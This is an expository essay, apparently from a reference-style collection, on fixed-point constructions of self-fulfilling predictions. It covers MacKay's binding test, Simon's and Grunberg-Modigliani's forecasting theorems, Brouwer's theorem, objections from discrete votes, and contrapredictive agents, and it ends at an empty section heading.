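# Fixed-point constructions of self-fulfilling predictions, and why they do not bind the agent they describe

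## What is a self-fulfilling prediction, and what would it mean for one to bind?

A self-fulfilling prediction is a prediction about a person that comes true if that person believes it and turns out false if they do not. This is possible because a person may hear a prediction and act differently as a result, whereas believing a weather forecast does not change the weather. Publishing a forecast about people can therefore make it inaccurate, and forecasters want to know how to write one that stays accurate after publication. For philosophers, the harder question is whether the person described has to believe a prediction that will be accurate provided they believe it. Philosophers and scientists have debated that question since the middle of the twentieth century, mainly as part of the larger dispute over whether a person whose every act follows from physical laws can still choose freely.

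### Four ways a prediction can depend on belief

Suppose Ann is about to choose between tea and coffee, and someone hands her a slip of paper with the words "You will choose tea". Her choice may depend on whether she believes the slip, which gives four cases. The two right-hand columns apply a test that the next part explains.

| The slip is | Drink if Ann believes it | Drink if she does not | Correct to believe it? | Incorrect to disbelieve it? |
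|---|---|---|---|---|
| true regardless | tea | tea | yes | yes |
| self-fulfilling | tea | coffee | yes | no |
| self-defeating | coffee | tea | no | yes |
| false regardless | coffee | coffee | no | no |

The first row describes Ann if she has settled habits. *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023) gives an example from its author's own habits. Anyone who inspected his brain before a hotel breakfast could predict that he would have a full English without beans, and he would believe the prediction because he never has beans with it. In the second row, Ann has no strong preference and does what the slip predicts if she trusts it. In the third, she dislikes being predictable, so becoming convinced that she will have tea is enough to put her off it.

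The fourth row covers both a devoted coffee drinker and a contrapredictive Ann, who does the opposite of whatever anyone tells her she will do. For the contrapredictive Ann, merely hearing the prediction makes it false, so it is self-defeating in a wider sense. The other slip that Ann might have received, "You will choose coffee", distinguishes the two cases, because the devotee would prove it right and the contrapredictive Ann would prove it wrong.

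Let x be the description on the slip. Ann's response function f(x) gives what she does if she sees x and believes it, and her non-belief response d(x) gives what she does if she sees x and does not believe it. In the self-fulfilling row, f(tea) = tea and d(tea) = coffee. Neither function covers predictions Ann never sees, which raise different issues.

A fixed point is a description x for which f(x) = x, meaning that x is accurate if believed. The devoted coffee drinker has one fixed point, coffee. The contrapredictive Ann has none, and an Ann who goes along with any slip she believes has two.

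With more than two possible answers, finding a fixed point can take some calculation. The Scottish physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay, whose argument started much of this debate, described a simple case in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). A scientist writes down what the breathing centre of someone's brain is doing and then shows that person the description. The excitement of reading it may change the person's breathing and make the description slightly out of date. But the scientist can work out this effect beforehand and write a description that becomes correct when the person reads it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after reading and believing a figure of x breaths a minute, Ann breathes at the rate f(x) = 10 + x/3. A prediction of 12 would be wrong, because reading it would bring her to 14. The fixed point is 15, because reading that figure would bring her to exactly 15.

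### The test for binding

MacKay also proposed a test for when a prediction leaves the person it concerns no room for legitimate disagreement. As Coghill reports it, the test asks whether I would be correct if I believed the prediction, and whether I would be incorrect if I disbelieved it. If both answers are yes, the prediction has what MacKay called an unconditional claim to my assent, and so it is binding. In the notation above, a yes to the first question requires f(x) = x, and a yes to the second requires d(x) = x.

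The slip passes only if it is true whether or not Ann believes it. If the slip is self-fulfilling, Ann is right whether she believes or disbelieves it, because disbelieving it leads her to drink coffee. She is therefore not obliged to take either attitude. If the slip is self-defeating, both attitudes are mistaken, so she still has no obligation to believe it.

In the breathing example, whether the slip binds Ann depends on why her breathing changes. If it changes because she believes the figure, she may breathe at some other rate when she dismisses it, and the slip does not bind. If it changes purely because she reads the figure, then d(15) is also 15 and she would be wrong to dismiss it. So a prediction can take its own effect into account and still be binding, as long as the effect does not depend on belief.

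The table doesn't distinguish between rejecting the slip as false and having no opinion about it. If Ann has no opinion, she makes no error whatever she drinks, though she misses a truth if she drinks tea. The difference doesn't affect the argument so far, provided Ann drinks the same thing either way.

The standard example of a binding prediction is an eclipse forecast. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, defined unconditional assent as assent to which a person is logically committed, "whether one likes it or not", once they accept the theory and data behind the claim. Nobody's opinion of the forecast affects the moon's motion. If x is the date that an astronomer announces, f(x) and d(x) both equal the true date for every x, so the true date is the only fixed point and it binds. The astronomer's calculations are physical events too, and Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism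 and the Paradox of Predictability*, note that the act of calculating has some gravitational effect on Jupiter's orbit, though one that astronomers can safely ignore.

Coghill objects that hardly anything deserves the word "unconditional". MacKay liked to use the time of sunset as an example, and Coghill once told an audience in Birmingham that the sun would set at 5:41 pm. They all accepted this until he added that he meant sunset in Livingston. His complaint about the word is fair, but MacKay had already said that the premises behind a forecast cannot claim unconditional assent. The test requires only that the forecast be independent of the hearer's attitude.

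Binding is also distinct from causation, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the state of Ann's brain this morning already settles that she will believe the self-fulfilling slip and drink tea. The slip is then accurate, but it still fails MacKay's test because d(tea) is coffee. If she had disbelieved the slip, she would have drunk coffee and so been right to disbelieve it. The test depends on what Ann would do under both attitudes, even though in a determined world she was only ever going to have one of them.

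### MacKay's paradox

MacKay came to the subject from electronics. He worked on radar during the war, then lectured in physics at King's College London, where he earned a doctorate on analogue computing in 1950. He also belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of young researchers, including Alan Turing, who met at the National Hospital in London to discuss brains and machines. At a meeting he later thought was in 1952, he presented what he called a curious paradox. Coghill reproduces his account of it.

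An instrument that MacKay called a cerebroscope would let Ann look at any part of her own brain. She could never see some states of her visual system this way, because seeing them would alter them, but someone could describe those states to her in words. A description would not help with the system that holds her beliefs, because accepting it would give her a new belief and so change the state it described. An onlooker could still know that state. MacKay often compared Ann's position to that of a microphone in front of the loudspeaker it feeds, where the sound keeps feeding back in a howl and never settles.

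Philosophers came to know the argument mainly through "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", which MacKay published in the journal *Mind* in 1960. A bibliography of his work from the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in the sciences, also lists "Brain and Will", which appeared in the magazine *The Listener* in May 1957, and a version of the argument for a philosophy congress in Venice in 1958.

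He argued that even if a person's brain is a fully deterministic mechanism, there is no complete and up-to-date description of it that she would be correct to believe and incorrect to disbelieve. Observers who keep their description to themselves may be right about what she will do, but for her the outcome is "logically indeterminate" until she makes up her mind.

The thesis concerns only complete descriptions, so a prediction about Ann can still bind her, as the slip does if she always drinks tea. In the 1960 talk, MacKay distinguished between parts of the brain. A person can believe a description of the part that looks after metabolism without disturbing anything, and a scientist can correct for the effect on breathing. The difficulty arises with the part that is "lying blank waiting to receive the description". MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, extended the point to two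 people in conversation. Each forms a picture of how the other is thinking, so no full specification of their joint future can be true regardless of what either thinks of it.

### Predicting from outside and from within

MacKay granted determinism for the sake of argument, as the hardest case for anyone who wants to defend free choice. Rummens and Cuypers call a universe deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, yields exactly one state for each later time. In symbols, Uₜ = L(U₀), where U₀ is the initial state, Uₜ is the state at a later time t, and L is a function that expresses the laws.

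An observer who knew U₀ and L could therefore predict everything, provided they stood outside the universe and did not affect it. This is external prediction. An embedded prediction is made by someone or something inside the universe, so making it is an event with consequences. Ann's slip is an embedded prediction. Someone wrote it, light from it reaches her eyes, and she reacts.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. Let P be the prediction on the slip and A be Ann's act. Both are physical events, so the initial state fixes both: P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀), where g and h again express the laws. An outside observer makes a further prediction, P*, which only has to equal A. That makes three equations in three unknowns, and she can always satisfy them. The predictor inside the universe has no P* to adjust. He succeeds only if P = A, but the first two equations already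 fix both quantities, so this third condition may not hold.

Suppose Ann drinks coffee if she believes a slip predicting that she will drink tea, and tea if she does not, and the laws of nature determine that she receives the slip and believes it. She will then drink coffee, as an outside observer correctly predicts, and the slip will be wrong. Unlike the observer, whoever writes the slip has to make a prediction that still comes true after Ann reads it. More intelligence would not remove this extra condition. Rummens and Cuypers give their embedded predictor unlimited powers of measurement and calculation, and he must still satisfy it.

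When Ann believes the slip, her act is A = f(P), and the condition P = A becomes P = f(P). The embedded predictor therefore needs a fixed point. Rummens and Cuypers expect that such equations generally have no solution, and they treat a person who goes along with every prediction as an exception. This seems too pessimistic, because the breathing example has a solution without requiring a person like that. By the time of MacKay's *Mind* paper, Herbert Simon had also proved that a published election forecast has a solution under certain conditions.

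MacKay thought a predictor could not allow in advance for the effect of belief when describing the part of the brain that holds beliefs, because the brain would already have to be in the state that the description was going to produce. Fink disagrees in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. In classical physics, telling someone a prediction is an interaction like any other, whose effects can in principle be calculated, so a prediction could include its own effects and remain true after the person hears it. Fink offers this as a fallible intuition and does not prove that such predictions exist.

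However, MacKay's reason for ruling them out is weaker than it looks. A description could match the state Ann's brain will be in once she has read and believed it, rather than its state before she reads it. This requires only that some x satisfies f(x) = x. Whether one does, when x has to describe a whole brain, is a mathematical question. MacKay replied that even such a description would fail the second part of his test, since Ann would not be incorrect to disbelieve it.

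## How can a forecast be built to come true once it is published?

Economists encountered this problem as a regress before MacKay published on it. A forecaster announces next year's wheat price, farmers plant more or less wheat in response, and the price turns out differently. If he anticipates their reaction and announces a corrected price, the farmers react to the corrected price, and he is wrong again. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) recalled in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress had led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences, and cited a 1928 book on economic forecasting by Oskar Morgenstern.

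Two papers from 1954 offered ways for a published forecast to come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the people concerned never hear, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true even though people react to it.

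### A price forecast that allows for its own effect

Their model describes the market for an ordinary commodity. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes it as p = R(P), where P is the price the forecaster publishes and p is the price that results. The function R covers both how suppliers form expectations and how the market then behaves. If every supplier believes the forecast, R is the response function f. A correct public prediction is a fixed point of R.

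Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, so that the market price is 150 minus half the price they expect. Without a published forecast, they expect 120 and the price is 90. A forecaster can correctly predict 90 if he keeps the prediction private. If he publishes 90 and the farmers believe him, they plant less and the price rises to 105. But if he publishes 100 and they believe him, the price is 150 − 50 = 100, as he predicted.

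Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a price exists if the variables are bounded, meaning that they have upper and lower limits, and the functions that connect them are continuous, so that a slightly different forecast never makes the outcome jump. Rochberg (1967) quotes their conclusion at length in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*. Grunberg and Modigliani considered these conditions sufficient but not necessary, and thought that the world normally meets them. They also assumed, without giving a reason, that a correct private prediction is possible, and concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction.

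The forecaster also has to know how far people will believe him. If no farmer believes the forecast of 100, they all go on expecting 120 and the price is 90. The forecast of 100 is therefore self-fulfilling. If instead half of them believe whatever he publishes, the average expectation is halfway between his forecast and 120, and the accurate forecast is 96. If he wrongly assumes full belief and publishes 100, the price will be 95. As Palacio-Vera points out, each assumption about belief gives a different correct prediction.

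### An election forecast that changes the winner

Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate forecast if the forecast influenced voters. Some voters may move towards the candidate shown ahead (the bandwagon effect), and others towards the candidate shown behind (the underdog effect).

A bandwagon effect can be rational. In *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, Cukierman (1986) models an electorate in which only some voters know how able the candidates are. A good poll result for one candidate partly reflects what these informed voters know, so it gives the uninformed voters a reason to think the candidate is more able. But the uninformed voters cannot tell how much of the support comes from ability and how much from a general shift in political opinion. When opinion shifts to the right, they credit the right-wing candidate with some extra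 ability, and that candidate wins by a larger margin than without polls.

Suppose candidate A would get 48% of the vote in a two-way race if nobody published a forecast. If a newspaper publishes a forecast that A will get a share p, and voters believe it, A gets

f(p) = 0.40 + 0.30p.

The numbers make sense if voters previously thought A had no chance of winning. Without a forecast, they vote as if A were going to get about 27%, since 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.267 = 0.48.

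The pollster's prediction of 48% is correct if it stays private. If the newspaper prints it, A's share becomes 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.48, or 54.4%, and the forecast is wrong. To come true once published, a forecast p must equal the share it produces, so p = 0.40 + 0.30p, which gives p = 0.40/0.70, or about 57.1%.

A would have lost without the forecast but wins comfortably with it. The 57.1% figure would have been false if the pollster had not published it or if voters had dismissed it. It is the only forecast that comes true when voters believe it, so a pollster who aims only at accuracy still decides this election. He could avoid changing the result only by keeping quiet or by publishing a forecast he knows to be wrong.

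The electorate as a whole is in the position Ann was in when she read her slip, but an individual voter is not. If the millions of other voters all believe the forecast, A will get 57.1% whatever this one voter thinks, so she would be wrong to disbelieve it.

Actual effects are probably much smaller than the one in the example. A research review cited by Rochberg found no evidence that polls or early broadcasts of results have a large net effect on who wins, though it could not exclude small effects. If A's share were 0.47 + 0.02p, printing 48% would give 47.96%, a difference too small for a pollster to bother correcting.

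### Why an accurate forecast exists

The election example has a solution because the response is a straight line with a suitable slope. Simon's result covers any continuous response, including curved ones. In a race between two candidates, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another equals zero somewhere between them.

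Let f(p) be A's share of the vote when voters believe a forecast of p. Both p and f(p) lie between 0 and 1. Define the gap between result and forecast as

g(p) = f(p) − p.

Let g(p) = f(p) − p be the gap. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative because it is a share of the vote. At p = 1 the gap is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive because a share cannot exceed 1. If the gap is zero at either end, that forecast is accurate. Otherwise, it is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since f is continuous, g is too, so g must equal zero at some p in between, where f(p) = p.

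Simon made the argument with a drawing, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reproduces. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side. A point on the left edge marks the result of forecasting 0, and a point on the right edge marks the result of forecasting 1. Wherever these points lie on their edges, any unbroken curve that joins them inside the square must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where forecast and result are equal.

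Guaranteeing that a correct forecast exists requires both continuity and bounds. If a share always closed one dollar above whatever price an analyst published, the function f(x) = x + 1 would be continuous, but no forecast would be right. Bounds exclude this case because the share could not close a dollar above a forecast already at the maximum price. Without continuity, the curve could jump over the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, without touching it.

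A forecaster often has to predict several numbers at once, and then the intermediate value theorem is not enough. Suppose there are three candidates, and the newspaper prints shares a for A and b for B, with the rest for C. A's supporters turn out in greater numbers when B looks strong, so A gets 0.40 + 0.20b. Some of C's supporters switch to B to stop A, so B gets 0.10 + 0.50a. If the forecaster fixes b at 25%, the right figure for A is 45%, but publishing that figure raises B's share to 32.5%. Correcting the figure for B then changes A's share again, so the forecaster has to find both figures together. In this example, he can do so by solving the two equations, which give 46.7% for A, 33.3% for B and 20% for C.

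With curved responses there may be no formula to solve, and the reasoning about gaps works only for two candidates. In a two-way race, the gap is a single number, so it cannot change sign without passing through zero. With three candidates, the gap has a direction in a plane, and it can turn to the opposite direction without shrinking to zero, as a clock hand does.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that a fixed point exists in these cases too. *Economic Networks* (2022) gives his theorem in a standard form: if C is a convex compact subset of n-dimensional space, and G is a continuous function from C into itself, then G has at least one fixed point in C. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two points of C stays inside C, and "compact" means that C is bounded and includes its edges. The possible results of a three-way race form a triangle, which has both properties.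 A ring is not convex because it has a hole, and turning it by a few degrees moves every point, so that rotation has no fixed point.

Two identical sheets of paper illustrate the two-dimensional case. If you crumple one without tearing it and drop it on the other so that no part hangs over the edge, at least one point of the crumpled sheet lies directly above the matching point of the flat one. The theorem allows more than one such point, so an election may have several accurate forecasts.

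### How the forecaster finds it

Brouwer's theorem does not give a method for finding the forecast, but in the two-way race a pollster could find it by working through the regress. Starting from 48%, the pollster would calculate that publishing that figure would give 54.4%, that publishing 54.4% would give 56.3%, and so on to 56.9% and 57.07%. Each correction is 30% of the one before, so the figures settle at 57.1%. Rochberg suggested using a power series to represent the total effect of a similar chain, in which investors sell because they expect other investors to sell. The pollster's series is 0.40 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.30² + …), which equals 0.40/0.70, or about 57.1%.

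An accurate forecast can exist even if repeated corrections do not converge on it, and the forecaster needs to publish only once. Suppose the wheat farmers react more strongly, so that over the usual range of prices a published forecast of P leads to a price of 250 − 1.5P. If the forecaster starts at 90 and corrects each forecast to the price that results, his next forecasts are 115, 77.5 and 133.75, each further from 100 than the last. If he publishes 100 at the outset, the price is 100. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as describing a forecaster who publishes one falsified prediction after another until he catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood it.

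To calculate the figure, though, the pollster needs to know the response function. If he thinks A's share will be 0.40 + 0.20p when it is really 0.40 + 0.30p, he will predict a tie at 50%, but A will win with 55%. Palacio-Vera regards this as a serious limitation of the 1954 price model. The forecaster would need to know every equation in it, including the one describing how much suppliers will believe him, so he might never discover the correct prediction even though it exists.

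The forecaster's task is easier in Palacio-Vera's own model, in which a large number of people each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and revise their expectations after getting them wrong. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If the group includes a significant proportion of hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe him. If everyone is a tracker, his difficulty is being credible enough, but if they all fully believe him, he can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is available.

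A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to construct when the economy itself is uncertain. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) revisited Grunberg and Modigliani's question using a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no public prediction that would be statistically correct if people believed it, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases where a public prediction of a social event would defeat itself, at least one correct prediction exists. Jordan's finding is consistent with the 1954 theorem, but it shows that the theorem's conditions are harder to meet when a forecast must be right on average across many possible states of the economy.

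### Does the proof establish anything about real voters?

The two 1954 papers considerably influenced economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on them in his 1961 work on rational expectations, the theory that people's expectations agree with what the correct economic model predicts. Philosophers and mathematicians were less impressed, and Simon's version drew most of the criticism.

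In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert raised three objections to Simon's proof. He said that it used continuous variables, although votes come in whole numbers. He also said that Simon assumed mathematics alone can establish facts about the world, even if only facts about what is possible. Finally, he called the proof superfluous because experience already shows that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

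*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, criticises Simon on different grounds. It disputes the assumption that people's reactions to social knowledge are a marginal nuisance for a science that otherwise resembles physics. It argues that Simon needed to prove something "protosociological", about how people relate to knowledge about themselves, rather than something mathematical. Simon replied in the same issue and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

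Aubert is right that a theorem cannot show how voters behave. The theorem establishes only that an accurate forecast exists if the response is continuous and bounded. Whether real responses are continuous is an empirical question, and Grunberg and Modigliani were making an empirical claim when they said that the world normally meets their conditions. The proof refutes only the argument that a forecast must fail simply because people react to it. That argument was meant to hold without any evidence about voters, so a mathematical counterexample is enough to answer it.

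The proof is still needed even though past forecasts have come true. They may have done so because voters hardly reacted to them, as the review Rochberg cites would suggest. Grunberg and Modigliani treated this as a separate case, where the public prediction coincides with the private one because people are indifferent to it. Success among indifferent voters would not show whether a forecast can succeed when voters do react.

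The complaint in *Inquiry* is stronger, because voters may care how the pollster arrived at his figure. Suppose they learn that his poll found 48% and that he printed 57.1% because he expected to influence them. Many would stop believing him, and the formula 0.40 + 0.30p, which describes people who do believe him, would no longer apply. Their new response may have its own fixed point, but finding it would require studying how people respond to a forecaster who has taken their response into account.

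### What rounding to whole votes does

The complaint about whole numbers came up again in 1998, after Steven Durlauf reviewed the cosmologist John Barrow's book *Impossibility* in Times Higher Education's *Taking it to the limits* (1998). Barrow had criticised Simon's proof in the book, and Durlauf thought he had missed the point about self-consistent prediction. Barrow replied in a letter to the same paper that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Simon's theorem appeared to conflict with the arguments of MacKay and the philosopher Karl Popper, which Barrow took to rule out predictions of this kind, and he explained the conflict by arguing that Simon's mathematics was invalid.

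The proof as Simon gave it fails when votes must be whole numbers, and small electorates can be used to see how. Suppose 1,000 voters respond as in the two-way race, with A's total rounded to the nearest vote. If the newspaper forecasts k votes for A, the total is 400 + 0.3k before rounding. A forecast of 571 gives 571.3, which rounds to 571, so the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 572 gives 571.6, which rounds to 572, so rounding has produced a second accurate forecast.

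Rounding can also remove the only fixed point. Suppose 100 voters lean towards the underdog, so that a newspaper forecast of k votes for A gives A 80.25 − 0.5k votes before rounding. The fixed point is then 53.5, which is not a possible number of votes. A gets 54 votes if the newspaper forecasts 53, and 53 if it forecasts 54. Every other whole-number forecast misses by more, so none is accurate, and to this extent Aubert and Barrow are right.

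The best forecasts are wrong by a single vote, however, and we can explain why using only whole numbers. Let F(k) be the number of votes that A gets, out of N, when the forecast is k. Suppose raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than J votes. At k = 0 the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at k = N it cannot be higher. So either some forecast is exactly right, or there are two neighbouring forecasts, k and k + 1, where the result is higher than the first forecast and lower than the second. From the first to the second, the gap F(k) − k goes from positive to negative but falls by at most J + 1, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by no more than (J + 1)/2 votes. For the 100 voters, J is 1, so the best forecast is wrong by at most one vote. This proof uses neither continuous variables nor Brouwer's theorem.

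A similar result holds in several dimensions, where the forecast may be any set of shares but the outcome can jump. *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions* (2025) attributes it to a 1961 theorem by Victor Klee. A function is ε-continuous if every point has a neighbourhood whose results all lie within ε of one another. Klee showed that such a function on a convex compact set has a point that it moves by no more than ε′, for any ε′ larger than ε. The 2025 paper replaces ε with a tighter bound that depends on the number of dimensions, and proves that this bound is the best possible. Rounding makes the outcome jump by only a vote or so at a time, so a forecast for a race with three or more candidates can also come within a few votes of the result.

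The forecaster's claim determines whether an approximate fixed point is enough. Newspapers usually print whole percentages. If the newspaper prints 57%, A gets 57.1%, which rounds to 57%. In an electorate of 30 million, rounding hides an error of one vote. That error matters only if the forecaster has named a winner and one vote decides the race.

Large jumps come from how people behave, not from the counting of votes. Suppose voters favour whichever candidate the forecast shows behind, so that A gets 55% if the forecast puts A below half and 45% otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least five points, however many people vote. The sociologist Richard Henshel made a related objection in 1995. As *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports it, some writers find the continuous reaction functions of the 1954 papers so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem would rarely apply.

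The vote total can change gradually with the forecast even though each voter makes a yes-or-no choice. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person switches options when their expectation about other people crosses a critical value. If a thousand voters all have different critical values, a small change in the forecast moves only a few of them, so the total changes gradually. The total jumps if they all have the same critical value.

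Barrow's objection is therefore weak against Simon's elections but strong against a prediction about one person. When N = 1, there are no other people to smooth out the response. The formula (J + 1)/2 still guarantees a forecast that is wrong by at most one vote, but one vote is the whole electorate. Ann will drink either tea or coffee, so if she is contrapredictive, both slips are wrong and no intermediate forecast is nearly right.

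## When is no self-fulfilling prediction possible?

A contrapredictive agent has no fixed point, so no prediction shown to it can be self-fulfilling. When only two acts are possible, every other kind of agent has at least one fixed point, because it either does the same thing whichever prediction it is shown or does what is predicted.

With more options, there are more ways to have no fixed point. Ann might respond to the prediction "tea" by choosing coffee, to "coffee" by choosing cocoa and to "cocoa" by choosing tea. Of the 27 possible response functions for three drinks, 8 have no fixed point, and the proportion rises towards 37% as the number of drinks grows. This count doesn't support Rummens and Cuypers, who expect a solution only in exceptional cases, though it doesn't show how real people respond.

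### A machine that does the opposite

Rummens and Cuypers describe a predictor who must write down 0 or 1 by a fixed time to predict which number an agent will later choose. The agent sees the prediction, P, and always chooses the other number, so the agent's choice, A, is not-P. The prediction is right only if P = A, which would require P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that.

The agent needs no free will, or even a mind. This program is contrapredictive:

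```
prediction = input("Will I print 0 or 1? ")
if prediction == "0":
    print("1")
else:
    print("0")
```

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton that doesn't need a computer. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and one of them will light at noon. At 11:59 a superintelligent predictor must press the button that matches the bulb it expects to light. A simple circuit detects which button the predictor pressed and lights the other bulb.

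People can also defy predictions announced to them. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a test in which someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven then turns the other way. A single round leaves open the possibility that an omniscient predictor would have announced the other direction, and that Scriven could not have defied that prediction. But if the guesses are random, each has one chance in two of matching the omniscient prediction, so the chance that none match in ten rounds is less than one in a thousand.

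A contrapredictive agent cannot falsify every prediction. Scriven noted that a vague prediction, such as "You will choose one of the drinks", comes true if the agent has to choose, and that an agent can prove wrong at most one fewer predictor than it has options. If Ann must choose tea or coffee and receives one slip predicting each, one slip will be right, though neither writer had grounds for confidence.

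### Why a better predictor does no better

A predictor could read every line of a program that prints the opposite of his prediction and still fail to predict its output, so the failure does not come from ignorance. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a predictor who finds no solution writes 0 by default. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that he will write 0 and the program will print 1. He cannot use this knowledge to write a correct prediction, because if he wrote 1 the program would print 0.

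They explain the failure as overdetermination. By their count, the embedded predictor must satisfy three conditions with only two unknowns. The default sets P = 0 and the program then gives A = 1, so nothing is left to adjust to make P equal A. An observer outside the universe can set her separate prediction, P*, to 1.

The agent cannot defy her either. To do so, it would have to follow the rule A = not-P*, but P* equals A, so its act would have to be its own opposite.

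An embedded predictor can succeed despite overdetermination. The extra equation, P = A, still holds for what Rummens and Cuypers call a "fatalist" mechanism, which always does what it reads. The program's predictor fails because of how the program responds to the prediction.

A predictor inside the universe can also be right. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that an embedded predictor can calculate that A = 1 and store the result in memory. The stored prediction is physical and correct, but the predictor cannot reveal it without making it false, so what matters is whether the prediction reaches the program. Rummens adds that the idea of an external predictor is not well defined, and that this is probably a good reason to drop it.

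A predictor who acts on a secret prediction may give it away. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent reads a driver's record and immediately refuses to cover him against collisions. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another serious accident. If the driver takes more care as a result, the agent's refusal has helped to make the prediction false.

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. This is right if "predictable" means that someone could work out what the system will do without telling the system. The program is as predictable in this sense as any other machine, but not if the predictor has to tell it the prediction before it acts.

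### Can an agent defy a prediction it never hears?

Scriven thought that keeping a prediction secret would not always help the predictor. He imagined an agent that cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets, knows everything the predictor knows, and can finish any calculation before it has to choose. This agent repeats the predictor's reasoning, finds out what he has predicted, and does something else.

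Scriven argued by contradiction. Suppose the information the predictor and the agent share correctly implies that the agent will choose 0. The rational predictor then predicts 0. The agent works this out and chooses 1, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all, and that some human behaviour is therefore essentially unpredictable, though science might still explain it afterwards.

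Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what the predictor can work out from it. In a deterministic universe, complete information about the initial state and the laws implies the act. But working out the act is a physical process, and the agent can reproduce that process and respond to the result.

It remains puzzling that a perfect reasoner should be unable to draw a conclusion that follows from what he knows. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, by the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, had already suggested an answer in 1966. Scriven's proof works only if the predictor and the agent both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to calculate what the agent will do, including the agent's calculations, and the agent has to reproduce the predictor's.

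Suppose, for simplicity, that each side needs at least one more step of calculation than the other has. A predictor with 1,000 steps can finish against an agent with 900. The agent runs out of steps before working out the prediction, so the prediction comes true. Against an agent with 1,100 steps, the predictor runs out first and has to guess. No pair of numbers allows both to finish. Scriven's proof assumes that some pair does, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this.

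They thought the assumption was easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. For any agent, there could be a predictor that can do enough calculation, and for any predictor, there could be an agent that can. It doesn't follow that any agent and predictor could both do enough when matched against each other. Giving the agent unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate forever.

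This refutes Scriven's claim that a single agent could be unpredictable to every possible predictor. But Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there is some possible agent it cannot predict. By Rummens and Cuypers's definition, that is enough to show that no embedded predictor could predict everything. Rummens and Cuypers also make the stronger claim that a single act can be unpredictable to every possible predictor. The short program supports this claim for predictors who have to reveal their predictions. It defeats all of them because it reads the prediction and doesn't have to reproduce the predictor's calculations.

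Victor Gijsbers more recently traced the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that the paradox can arise even if the prediction is not revealed. If an agent can run the same algorithm as the predictor, it can do the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts, and the algorithm's prediction will be wrong no matter who runs it. Rummens accepts Gijsbers's example as valid but denies that every case works this way. When the predictor writes 0 by default, for instance, what the program will print is decidable.

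### Does the faster calculator win?

A predictor who works out that the agent will choose 1 after reading 0 might secretly change his prediction to 1. If the agent discovers the change, it switches to 0, and he has to change his prediction again. Rummens and Cuypers say that the statistician I. J. Good, in a 1971 paper on free will and speed of computation, held that the outcome depends on who calculates faster. They attribute the same view to Lewis and Richardson, but those two wrote about the total amount of calculation, which can be limited by speed or in other ways.

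If each round takes some time, the faster side wins. But for any predictor we can imagine a faster agent, so no predictor can beat every agent. If both sides calculate infinitely fast, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 without settling, because P = not-P has no solution.

The predictor is guaranteed to succeed only if he is infinitely fast and the agent is not. He can then wait until the agent has no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers object that this is hardly prediction, since a faster agent would force him to wait until an even smaller fraction of a second before the act.

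A deadline for the prediction avoids a race between the predictor and the agent. In Takács's example, the predictor has to press a button a minute before noon, which gives the circuit plenty of time to light the other bulb. The predictor must settle on one colour by 11:59, however quickly it calculates. Lewis and Richardson made a similar point about a predictor who reverses his prediction to allow for the agent's defiance. However often he reverses it, the agent responds to the final version.

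### Telling the agent a probability

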